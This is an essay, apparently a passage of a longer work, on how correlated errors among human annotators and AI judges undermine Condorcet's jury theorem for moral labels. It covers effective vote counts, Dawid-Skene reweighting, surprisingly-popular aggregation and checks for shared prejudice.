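Suppose two annotators, Priya in Leeds and Tom in Ohio, both read the question about looking at a partner's messages, and both wrongly answer "acceptable". Their votes are causally independent, because neither influenced the other. But they are not independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires. Priya's mistake is a sign that the wording misleads people, and Tom read the same wording, so he is more likely to make the same mistake.

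Judges' errors can be correlated even when the judges don't affect one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes assuming otherwise as a tempting mistake. When Swiss men voted on women's suffrage in 1959, the ballot was secret, so few could have copied a neighbour's vote, but nearly all had grown up in a country where only men voted.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, separates common causes, which can affect several people's votes, from private causes, which can affect only one. One annotator's bad night's sleep is a private cause. Common causes include the wording of the question, the instructions, the permitted answers, and whatever annotators learned about privacy from the same films and newspapers. Some common causes have no bearing on the question. Dietrich imagines birdsong that puts a whole courtroom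 in an optimistic mood and makes every judge a little more likely to believe the defendant.

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and forbids them to talk to each other. The advisers all use the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. Most of them will miss the recession, and so will most additional advisers who read the same figures.

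If we already knew that the sentence about the messages misleads people, we would learn nothing more about Tom from Priya's mistake. Only private causes, such as Tom's bad night, would still affect whether he gets it right. Their votes are then conditionally independent, meaning independent once we hold the common causes fixed. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle that if things are correlated but don't affect each other, they have common causes, and the correlation disappears when those causes are held fixed.

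### A crowd that stops improving

Suppose a developer has 1,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. On 800 straightforward questions, each annotator is right with probability 0.8. The other 200 are misleading, perhaps because the description leaves out an important fact, and each annotator is right with probability 0.3. Within each type, annotators err independently. A single annotator will get about 640 of the straightforward questions and 60 of the misleading ones right, or 70% overall.

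The table shows how often the majority is right. The last column gives Condorcet's prediction for judges who are also right 70% of the time but whose errors are fully independent.

| Judges | Plain questions | Misleading questions | All questions | Condorcet's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% | 83.7% |
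| 13 | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 1.7% | 80.3% | 98.3% |
| 101 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80.0% | almost 100% |

Adding judges makes the majority more accurate on plain questions and less accurate on misleading ones. At first the gains outweigh the losses, because there are four times as many plain questions. By 13 judges the majority makes hardly any mistakes on plain questions, but adding more judges can still make it get wrong the few misleading questions it was getting right. Accuracy therefore peaks at 80.7% and then falls back towards 80%.

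With 25 judges, about 197 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, nearly all of them on misleading questions. The wrong labels have almost as much support as the right ones, because 70% of the judges vote for the wrong answer on a typical misleading question and 80% vote for the right answer on a typical plain one.

Improving the questions would raise accuracy much more than recruiting more annotators. If the developer turned half of the misleading questions into plain ones, for instance by adding the missing facts, a panel of three would be right 82.8% of the time, which is more often than a panel of any size would be on the original questions.

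A large crowd can be less accurate than one person. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half the problems are easy and half are difficult. Each judge is right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones, or 74% of the time overall. A huge crowd is right on every easy problem and wrong on every difficult one, so its accuracy is 50%.

### Why independence and competence are hard to get together

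Whether the developer's annotators satisfy Condorcet's premises depends on what we hold fixed. If we draw one of the 1,000 questions at random without looking at its type, the annotators are competent, because each is right with probability 0.7, but they are not independent. Tom is right with probability 0.76 if Priya is right and 0.57 if she is wrong, because learning that she is wrong raises the probability that the question is misleading from 20% to 47%.

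If we hold the type of question fixed, knowing Priya's answer no longer helps us predict Tom's, so the annotators are independent. But they are not competent on misleading questions, where each is right with probability 0.3.

The Stanford entry describes a version of Condorcet's theorem, the conditional jury theorem, that allows for common causes. It requires judges to be independent given certain facts, and to be better than chance whatever those facts are. If both conditions hold, the majority of a large enough group is again almost infallible. It is hard to choose facts that satisfy both conditions. Many versions of the theorem hold fixed only the correct answer, which leaves the votes correlated through shared wording and upbringing. Holding all the common causes fixed makes independence believable, but some combinations of causes will mislead most people, which violates the second condition.

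Competence and independence would both hold for a set of questions that included no misleading ones. Dietrich argues that real sets of problems are rarely like that, and that people tend to defend the theorem by thinking about questions in general when they argue for competence, but about one particular question and its evidence when they argue for independence. We usually can't check whether a particular question is misleading, because we would have to know its correct answer.

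Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by weakening the competence premise. Their theorem, which the Stanford entry calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem, keeps independence given the common causes. It allows judges to do worse than chance on some questions, as long as their competence is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. For example, competence must be 0.7 at least as often as 0.3, and 0.9 at least as often as 0.1.

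If these premises hold, larger groups are more reliable, but their accuracy need not approach 100%. It approaches the share of questions on which judges are better than chance, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance. This result is more believable than Condorcet's because it makes a very large panel's accuracy depend on whether the shared evidence and circumstances lead most people to the right answer.

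The developer's annotators don't meet the new competence premise, because their competence is 0.3 on a fifth of the questions and exactly 0.7 on none. This is why accuracy could fall after 13 judges. If their competence on plain questions were 0.7 instead of 0.8, they would meet the premise, and accuracy would rise steadily from 62% towards 80%. But they would be less accurate than the original annotators at every panel size. Failing the premise therefore means only that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a larger panel will be more accurate, not that the judges are poor.

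The weaker premise is harder to defend for moral questions than for economic ones. Dietrich argues that being wrong most of the time is unstable in most fields, since anyone who noticed it could do better by reversing all their judgments. Economists have a chance to notice because they learn whether a recession came, but annotators seldom learn that they were wrong about a moral question. The premise still seems safe for a dataset made up mainly of everyday cases like mocking a stammer. It is much less safe for a dataset of contested questions, which may contain a large share of misleading ones.

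### The effective number of votes

A survey statistician would ask how many independent votes would be as informative as the ones we have. Suppose that each vote has variance v (a measure of how much it varies) and that the average correlation between two votes is r. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. When the votes are correlated, each one also varies together with the n − 1 others, and the variance of the average becomes

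(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

An average of m independent votes would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Votes count in full when the correlation between them, r, is 0, and all count together as one vote when r is 1. Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of votes, m. At r = 0.1, 100 votes count as about nine independent votes, and 1,000 count as 9.9. No number of votes can count as more than ten, because m approaches 1/r as the number of votes, n, grows.

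The formula describes how precise an average is. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call an act wrong. If they are independent, 60% estimates what such people would say with a typical error of about 5 points. At r = 0.1 the error is about 16 points, so the apparent majority could easily disappear if the developer worded the question differently.

In the developer's example, the correlation between two annotators' errors is about 0.19, so 25 annotators are worth about 4.5 independent votes. That figure does not directly measure how often the majority is right. Five independent judges who were each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority 84% of the time, but no panel in the example does so more than 81% of the time.

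The same correlation can also be harmless. Suppose that annotators are right with probability 0.95 on 39% of questions and 0.54 on the rest. Their average competence is still 0.7 and the correlation is still 0.19, so the effective number of votes is the same. But each annotator is now more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so the majority of a large enough panel would be right nearly every time. To know whether correlated errors limit a panel's accuracy, we have to know whether some questions lead most people to the wrong answer or are only harder than others.

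### Wording and experience as common causes

The two free-will questions that Björnsson discusses, one about a particular murderer and one about people in general, got 72% and 14% "yes" answers. Suppose a developer picks one of them at random and shows it to every annotator. If both are versions of the same question, the choice of wording alone creates a correlation of 0.34 between any two annotators' answers. By the formula, even a million annotators would then count as fewer than three independent votes.

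Another study of the same contrast found a smaller gap, 79% against 52%, which gives a correlation of 0.08 and a ceiling of about twelve votes. Other differences in presentation matter too. In one study, 87% attributed responsibility when the story explained people's decisions in terms of thoughts and plans, and 41% did when it described brain processes.

The developer could instead give each annotator a wording chosen at random. The wording would then be a private cause and would no longer bias everyone in the same direction. This is easy and worth doing, but it can't remove a fault that all the wordings share.

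Some errors come from how people read the question. Björnsson describes experiments in which participants read that everything a person did followed from the past and the laws of nature. Well over half still thought there was some chance that the person would do something else. Of these, 63% held the person fully responsible, compared with 46% of those who saw no such chance. Participants who misread the story were not judging the case as described, and recruiting more people like them would repeat the misreading.

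Björnsson worries that participants in surveys of moral judgment have much the same evidence. They have similar intuitions, and have all spent their lives blaming people, being blamed and hearing excuses. The first few judges may therefore contribute a good deal, but later ones increasingly repeat what earlier ones contributed. He doesn't think this happens because participants copy each other, since researchers recruit most of them from large online pools. He suggests that a large crowd of ordinary people might add little to the judgment of specialists, who know most of what the crowd knows and some arguments as well. The specialists' votes aren't fully independent either, because philosophers tend to rely on the same few bodies of argument.

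### Does conformity affect people who work alone?

Hill and Garner, in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, use psychological research to argue that people who take moral positions in public to gain status conform too much for the theorem to apply, so their consensus shouldn't be trusted. Annotators answer in private and for pay, so only some of this research applies to them.

In Solomon Asch's famous experiments, participants judged the lengths of lines. They were wrong about 1% of the time when they judged alone, and 37% of the time when several actors first gave the same wrong answer. A 2012 study found something similar for a moral question. Participants answered it privately, then in a group of actors who disagreed with them, then privately again. In the group, 80% shifted their position, and they did not shift back when alone.

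In both experiments participants heard what other people thought. Annotators normally don't, so these findings give little reason to worry about them. But an annotation website that displayed earlier votes, or an answer suggested by a model, could make annotators conform even if nobody could see who had answered what. Hill and Garner cite a review of many experiments like Asch's, which found about as much conformity when the group would never learn the participant's answer. People seem to conform partly because they treat the majority's answer as evidence, and not only to protect their reputation.

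People can also hide their opinions without hearing anyone else's. Researchers compared direct questions with indirect ones that did not require people to reveal their own view, and found that about 30% of Americans were concealing opposition to affirmative action. In a study of immigration, 31% were concealing a wish to restrict it. This bears on paid annotation because a developer asks direct questions and can reject a worker's answers. The pressure to hide a view is probably weaker than in an interview, since the annotator is alone with a screen.

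People who hide their opinions don't always make labels less accurate. If the respectable answer is correct, those who give it insincerely improve the result. But their votes then all depend on what their society currently considers respectable. If the respectable answer in Marta's town is to turn Roma families away, a kinder person there may hide that kindness and vote the same way, and both the sincere and the insincere votes will be wrong.

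Annotators also bring opinions they formed long before the task by listening to parents, friends and experts. The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Hill and Garner criticise, points out that people hardly ever accept such testimony blindly. Even young children reject an implausible claim from a parent. So when a thousand people accept a view they heard from someone else, each has checked it a little, and their agreement adds some evidence. Hill and Garner grant this, but reply that people check claims from their own side far less strictly. Both points seem right. Dependence is a matter of degree, and a thousand people who half-check an opinion count as more than one vote but far fewer than a thousand.

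### Panels of AI judges

Dependence is easier to measure among the AI judges that now do some of the annotators' work, because researchers can ask the same models thousands of questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to say whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

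The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

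Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two different companies.

Newer models may be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. When choosing the better of two replies on a general test, each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent votes. On a set of safety preferences, the closest of these tests to moral judgment, the correlation was 0.60 and the models were right only 71% of the time on average.

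Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the recorded answer is wrong and all three models give the right one, the calculation counts three correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the recorded answers at random hardly changed the correlation among ten smaller models. But annotators who share a prejudice would make mistakes that are not random, and a safety dataset could well contain such mistakes.

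Their results also confirm that more effective votes don't always mean more correct answers. On the general test, a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was worth 3.8 votes, against 1.4 for the three leading models, but its majority was right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%). On the safety preferences, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed each combination.

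The number also depends on what the developer wants to know. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 models on the same kind of language tasks that Kohli used. Measured by whether each model gave the correct answer, the panel was worth about two votes. Measured by how well it reproduced the spread of human answers, it was worth between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. A developer who wants to know how divided people are would therefore learn more from four randomly chosen people than from all 32 models.

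### How correlated are human annotators?

Kohli also made a rough estimate for people. Ten human answers to each item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, much lower than among the models. This comparison favours the humans because the majority of the human annotators defined the correct answer, so the estimate leaves out any error that most of them shared. If 90 of the 100 annotators misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading became the correct answer and the other ten were counted as wrong.

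Comparable figures for moral questions are hard to find, because measuring how errors correlate requires knowing which answers are wrong. Researchers usually report agreement instead, often on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described, scoring 0.92, but scored only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), annotators scored 0.50 on a similar scale when they judged stance, but 0.22 when they judged acceptability.

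People can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, a collection of pictures with moral ratings, mentions that raters may agree because they interpret the rating scale the same way. Shared training can have a similar effect. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people followed the same instructions to mark which of 150 passages used moral language to press a demand. Two student assistants with a few months on the project marked 23 to 24% of them, while three more experienced researchers marked 38% on average and agreed with each other most. The experienced researchers may have become better at the task, or they may have absorbed the same habits.

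Agreement does set some limits on how correlated errors can be. On a two-way question, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p and their errors have correlation r, the probability that they agree is

A = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

In one set of verdicts from *Moral Safety in LLMs* on which action was preferable, pairs of annotators agreed 66% of the time on average. If each dilemma had a correct answer, independent annotators who were each right 78% of the time would agree this often. So would annotators who were right 70% of the time and whose errors had a correlation of 0.19, as in the developer's example, or annotators who were right half the time, with a correlation of 0.32.

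The correlation can be at most 0.32, whatever the value of p, because people whose errors were more alike would have agreed more often. Their disagreement is therefore mildly reassuring. A large human panel should be worth at least three independent votes on dilemmas like these, and perhaps many more. But the limit applies to the average over all 100 dilemmas, and nearly everyone could still have been wrong about a few of them.

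The limit is of little use when people mostly agree. Suppose that pairs of Marta's neighbours agree on 95% of questions about how to treat Roma families. They could agree that often if each were right 97% of the time and erred independently, if each were right half the time and they shared almost all their errors, or if each were right only 3% of the time.

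## Whether shared error can be detected from the votes

Marta's neighbours would agree with one another about Roma families equally often whether each of them was right 3% or 97% of the time. A full table of who gave which answer to which question contains more information than the rate of agreement, and statisticians have long used such tables to work out which judges to trust.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

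The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in patients' records without knowing the true entries. They could have scored the observers against the true entries, or worked out the likely entries from the observers' reliability, but they knew neither. Their method therefore guesses one, uses it to estimate the other, and alternates between them until the estimates settle.

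Suppose five annotators answer nine moral questions, with W for "wrong" and A for "acceptable".

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Matches with majority labels | Matches with revised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | W | A | W | A | A | A | A | W | W | 7 | 8 |
| Sam | W | A | W | W | W | A | A | W | W | 7 | 8 |
| Uma | A | W | W | W | A | W | A | W | A | 6 | 5 |
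| Vic | A | A | A | W | A | A | W | W | A | 6 | 5 |
| Yan | W | W | A | W | A | A | A | A | A | 6 | 5 |
| Majority | W | A | W | W | A | A | A | W | A | | |

1. Guess the answers. The majority answer to each question becomes its provisional label. For question 9 this is "acceptable", by three votes to two.
2. Score the annotators. Ruth and Sam match seven of the nine labels, and the others match six.
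3. Reweight the votes. A vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds of their answer by p/(1 − p). That is 3.5 for Ruth and Sam and 2 for the others. On question 9, "wrong" gets 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 and "acceptable" gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the label changes to "wrong". The other eight labels stay the same.
4. Repeat. Ruth and Sam match eight of the revised labels and the others match five, so their votes now multiply the odds by 8 and 1.25. "Wrong" leads on question 9 by 64 to about 2. No label changes this time, and the procedure stops.

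Two annotators have outvoted three because the three were more often in the minority on other questions. This simplified version picks one answer per question at each step, as does the version in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021). Dawid and Skene's original method keeps a probability for every possible answer and allows for annotators who recognise some answers better than others. Nine questions are far too few to estimate anyone's reliability, but with thousands the method is good at finding people who click at random.

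### Reversing every answer

The procedure compares each annotator only with other annotators. Ruth's votes match the revised labels on eight of nine questions. If those labels are correct, her competence is best estimated at 8/9, and the probability of her nine votes is (8/9)^8 × (1/9), or about 0.043. If all nine labels are wrong, she is right only once, her competence is best estimated at 1/9, and the probability of her votes is (1/9) × (8/9)^8, which is the same.

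The same holds for the other four annotators, and for a table of any size. If neither answer was more likely beforehand, reversing every true answer and replacing every competence p with 1 − p doesn't change the probability of the votes. We therefore can't determine which explanation is true by collecting more votes. Starting from the majority answers only builds in a preference for one explanation.

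*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists three assumptions that researchers use to choose between the explanations: every annotator has a competence of at least one half, the average competence is at least one half, or one particular annotator's competence is at least one half. With the third assumption, a developer who has good independent reasons to trust Ruth could use her answers to choose between the explanations without assuming anything about most people.

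A shared prejudice is harder to detect when it affects only some questions, as it usually does. Suppose ten annotators from Marta's town answer 80 questions about everyday cruelty and 20 about Roma families. Each is right on 76 of the everyday questions, and their mistakes fall on different questions, so the majority is right on all 80. On the other 20, nine annotators always give the hostile answer, while the tenth, Luka, always gives the correct one. Luka is therefore right on 96 questions and each of the others on 76, but the method scores them against the majority labels, so each of the nine scores 96 and Luka scores 76. A vote from one of the nine then multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 24, while Luka's multiplies them by only about 3.2.

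Estimating reliability separately for the questions about Roma makes things worse. Luka's votes match none of the labels for those questions, so the method counts each vote as evidence for the opposite answer.

If the nine were fair and Luka were prejudiced, the scores would still be 96 and 76, and it would be right to give his votes less weight. Weighting annotators by estimated reliability therefore protects a dataset from prejudices held by a few of them, but makes prejudices held by most of them harder to outvote.

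Dawid and Skene's model can also fail without a prejudiced majority. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), its key assumption is that annotators' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. Judges who make the same mistakes break this assumption, and the model can give them more weight because they agree with one another.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining scores from 11 to 20 language models. On a dataset about which of two replies is safer, Dawid and Skene's method matched the reference answers 55% of the time, compared with 70% for a simple majority. On comparisons of summaries, it matched them 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the majority. Kohli studied a panel of nine AI judges that provided about as much information as two independent votes. He found that reweighting the judges closed at most 11% of the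 gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues' method looks for hidden factors that move many judges' scores together. One factor should be the quality of the reply, and others may be biases, such as a preference for long replies. The scores alone don't show which factor is quality, so for numerical ratings the method by default picks the factor with the strongest influence across all the judges. This is reasonable when biases are weaker than quality or affect only some judges. On the 20 questions about Roma families, however, the strongest shared influence is hostility. For cases where the default may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples rated by humans, which is evidence from outside the judges' scores.

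### Pooling the judgments of AI models

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to moral questions. Language models scored 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), once for each of five moral theories. The procedure estimates the probability that each act is acceptable, then estimates how each model tends to score acceptable and unacceptable acts, and repeats both steps. It gives more influence to models that separate the two kinds of act more clearly and consistently.

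The scores would be fitted equally well if the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" were swapped throughout. Yuan and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by starting from the assumption that models score acceptable acts near 1 and unacceptable acts near 0. This is reasonable for models in general, but it doesn't help with a kind of act that most of them misjudge.

One test of the method included a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under simple averaging, its extreme scores had so much influence that it agreed with the pooled verdict more closely than any real model did. Under the tested method, it had little effect. This shows that the method resists noise, but it provides little evidence about shared error, because a random model's errors are independent of the other models' errors.

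They also retrained models that disagreed with the pool, which raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with the pooled verdicts on duty-based ethics from 38 to 59 on a 100-point scale. Yuan and colleagues take such improvements as a sign that the pooled verdicts contain coherent moral knowledge. The improvements are weaker evidence than this suggests, because a model can learn a consistent prejudice just as it learns a consistent principle. If Luka were a model, this procedure might train him to agree with his neighbours. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than correctness, and that how to recognise a better moral consensus remains an open question.

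Another approach limits the damage any one judge can do. If three AI judges rate a reply 7, 8 and 0 out of 10, the last because software failed to read the judge's output, the average is 5 but the median is 7. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) extend this to judges who rate several qualities at once by using the geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the judges' ratings is smallest. In one test, they replaced 30% of a three-judge panel's ratings with random extremes. The typical error was about 1.45 with the average and 1.18 with the geometric median. With no faults added, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%.

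The guarantee covers panels in which fewer than half the judges are corrupted and the rest are unbiased. Acharya and colleagues point out that a corrupted majority could imitate any result, so nobody could recover the truth without further assumptions. The requirement that the rest be unbiased is just as important. If a reply deserves a 4, but its confident tone leads all three judges to rate it 7, 8 and 8, the median is 8 and no judge looks faulty. Such shared errors are likely, since Acharya and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between pairs of their models in whether each came close to the reference ratings.

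### Answers that are more popular than people expect

All these methods use only people's or models' own answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) also ask people to predict how others will answer. They then select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

They illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is large and historic, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outvoted. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

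Suppose that 65% of annotators call an act permissible, but on average they predict that 75% will. "Wrong" gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule selects "wrong".

To see why this could work, suppose that 85% of people would call the act permissible if it were permissible, and 65% would if it were wrong. Everyone knows these two figures, but nobody knows which applies. Each person therefore predicts an average of the two, weighted by how likely they think the act is to be permissible. If everyone starts out thinking this is 53% likely, those who vote "permissible" will predict about 77%, and those who vote "wrong" about 72%, for an average of 75%. The act is in fact wrong, so the actual share is 65%, and "wrong" gets more votes than predicted. In this model the correct answer always does, because everyone gives some weight to the situation in which that answer would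 be less popular.

Prelec and colleagues prove that asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will vote. People can give the same votes with the same confidence on two questions that have opposite correct answers.

The proof that the rule works assumes a very large group of ideal reasoners who start from the same background beliefs, each receive a separate piece of evidence, and know how votes would divide under either answer. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. For instance, people who find prediction too hard and say 50% only pull the result back towards the majority's answer.

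Across 490 factual questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority. It made 48% fewer on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The general knowledge study was the only one to recruit from Mechanical Turk, and its participants mostly predicted fairly even splits, so the rule's answer could seldom differ from the majority's.

Its results on modern art are the most relevant to shared error. People tend to assume an unfamiliar painting is cheap, since most paintings are. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Voting counted the same background assumption once for every voter. The rule corrected for this, in effect lowering the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

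Prelec and colleagues count it as an advantage that the rule also applies to questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy. The rule does give an answer to a moral question, but its justification requires that people would vote differently if the act were wrong than if it were permissible, and that they have a fair idea of how the votes would differ. This is believable when the disagreement comes from a fact that only some people know. Annotators who have learned how farmers keep pigs may well expect to be outvoted by people who haven't, much like people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

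It is less believable when verdicts come from upbringing and would be the same whichever answer was right. A surprise may then show only that people have misjudged their neighbours, perhaps because some of them hide what they think. If a fifth of Marta's town privately sympathises with Roma families, but everyone expects almost nobody to, an anonymous survey would make the kind answer surprisingly popular. In a city where people are ashamed of hostility to Roma, the hostile answer could win in the same way. Researchers can look up state capitals to see whether the rule helped, but they can't look up the answers to moral questions, so a developer should treat a surprising result as a reason to examine the question, not as a label.

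The rule also can't supply evidence that nobody has. Prelec and colleagues accept that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. If the town had no Luka, and everyone gave the hostile answer and expected everyone else to give it, no answer would be more popular than people predicted.

### Evidence from outside the vote

A developer can look for shared errors by comparing groups with different histories and interests. Suppose two groups answer 200 questions, each with two possible answers, and their majorities disagree on 30. If both groups understood the questions the same way, one of the two majorities is wrong on each of those 30, so at least 30 of the 400 majority labels, or 7.5%, are wrong. This comparison can reveal local prejudices, such as the one in Marta's town, and errors that serve one group's interests.

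Agreement between groups is reassuring only if the groups are likely to make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading AI models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between models from the same company (0.40). The correlation between these leading models and weaker, openly available ones was only 0.07. Similarly, recruiting people from five countries may add little variety if they are all young, urban and fluent in English.

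Rewording the question can reveal shared error even within one group. For example, a developer can describe a search of a partner's messages from the phone owner's viewpoint, or ask whether the search is wrong instead of whether it is acceptable. If the majority changes sides, the original label depended on the wording.

Substituting one person for another in the question can also expose prejudice. Suppose 95% of Marta's neighbours say a campsite owner should not turn a family away at night in the rain, but 90% of a separate sample say the owner may do so when the family is Roma. Unless somebody can point to a relevant difference, at least one of these majorities is wrong, and we can see this without an outsider's opinion. The test is less useful when people openly defend the difference. For example, many would answer differently about a dog and a pig, and would say the animals deserve different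 treatment.

People affected by an act can report harms that others have overlooked, as Roma families could after a campsite turned them away. But they also have a stake in the answer, as burglars do in the punishment for burglary. If their verdict differs from everyone else's, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show who is right. Their reports of their experience are often better evidence than their votes, because others can check parts of a report and consider whether it changes their own judgment.

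Developers can also mix in test questions whose answers they regard as settled. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of such trusted examples for AI judges, both to measure shared errors and to choose a voting method. The best method depends on whether nearly all the judges fail together or only a vulnerable group does. The researchers used 100 trusted examples to choose a method for each of eight factual datasets, and they selected a plain majority vote every time. Trusted examples can therefore show that a more elaborate method is unnecessary.

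Test questions can reveal errors only on the kinds of question they include. Marta would do very well on a test about stammering children and hot cars. If a shared error affects 2% of a dataset, a random sample of 100 questions has a 13% chance of missing it entirely (0.98^100). Moral questions add a further difficulty, because the answers that are easiest to regard as settled are those that nearly everyone now accepts, such as that slavery is wrong. If nearly everyone is making a mistake today, the people who write the answer key are probably making it too.

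Some shared errors could therefore survive all of these checks. Suppose that people everywhere care too little about those who will live a thousand years from now. Every group a developer could recruit would have the same bias and the same interest in cheap energy. Replacing "people alive today" with "people born in 3026" might change the answers, but annotators would say that the date matters. The people affected could not reply, and whoever wrote the test questions would share the bias. Dawid and Skene's method would treat a single annotator who objected much like one who had not read the question.

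## What a single majority label leaves out

An act gets the majority label "wrong" whether 51 or 95 of 100 annotators call it wrong. A model trained only on such labels cannot learn which questions divided people.

Vote shares distinguish a narrow majority from a large one. Developers normally train reward models using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two replies' scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the more popular reply. A 51% majority implies a gap of 0.04, and a 95% majority implies a gap of 2.94. If the developer stores only the winner, both comparisons get the same label, and training keeps widening both gaps.

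### Why annotators split

Suppose five people judge whether it is acceptable for a parent to read their teenager's diary, and split three to two. The split may be noise, perhaps because someone clicked the wrong button. The question may be ambiguous, leading two people to imagine a child in danger and three to imagine a nosy parent. Or all five may have imagined the same situation and reasonably disagreed about how much a teenager's privacy matters.

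The developer can safely discard the minority's answer only if it is noise. If the question was ambiguous, the minority may have correctly answered another reading of it, and the developer should rewrite the question. If people reasonably disagree, the split is part of what the developer wanted to know. The question may then have no correct answer by the standard of reasonable consensus. A moral realist would say one side is still mistaken, but a three-to-two vote is poor evidence about which.

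Developers can often find out what caused a split. People who answered carelessly will often change their answers when asked again a week later, and adding the missing details should shrink a split that came from ambiguity. A split that remains after both tests is a real disagreement, though not necessarily a reasonable one, since one side may be prejudiced.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why annotators disagreed in two collections of comparisons between chatbot replies. Annotators preferred different replies in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. In the samples the researchers read, more than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as an unclear request or a reply's length and complexity. Errors in the replies played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in one collection and 24% in the other. Some disagreements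 had moral content, as when a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and one reply listed some while the other said there were none. But most concerned taste, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often moral disagreements are noise.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its dataset, 23 trained annotators had marked moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty in about 35,000 tweets. A standard model that predicted the same answer for every annotator scored 62.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed values and false alarms. A model that also learned each annotator's habits scored 72.8. Knowing who was answering would not have improved the predictions if the disagreements had been pure noise.

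Such habits need not be moral convictions, since some annotators may just have had a lower threshold for saying that a tweet was about loyalty. A simpler version of the model, which learned only how readily each annotator reported a given value, scored 66.8. Annotators were also identifying values in a text, and people who agree on which values a text contains can still disagree about whether an act is wrong.

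### A slight preference against a grave harm

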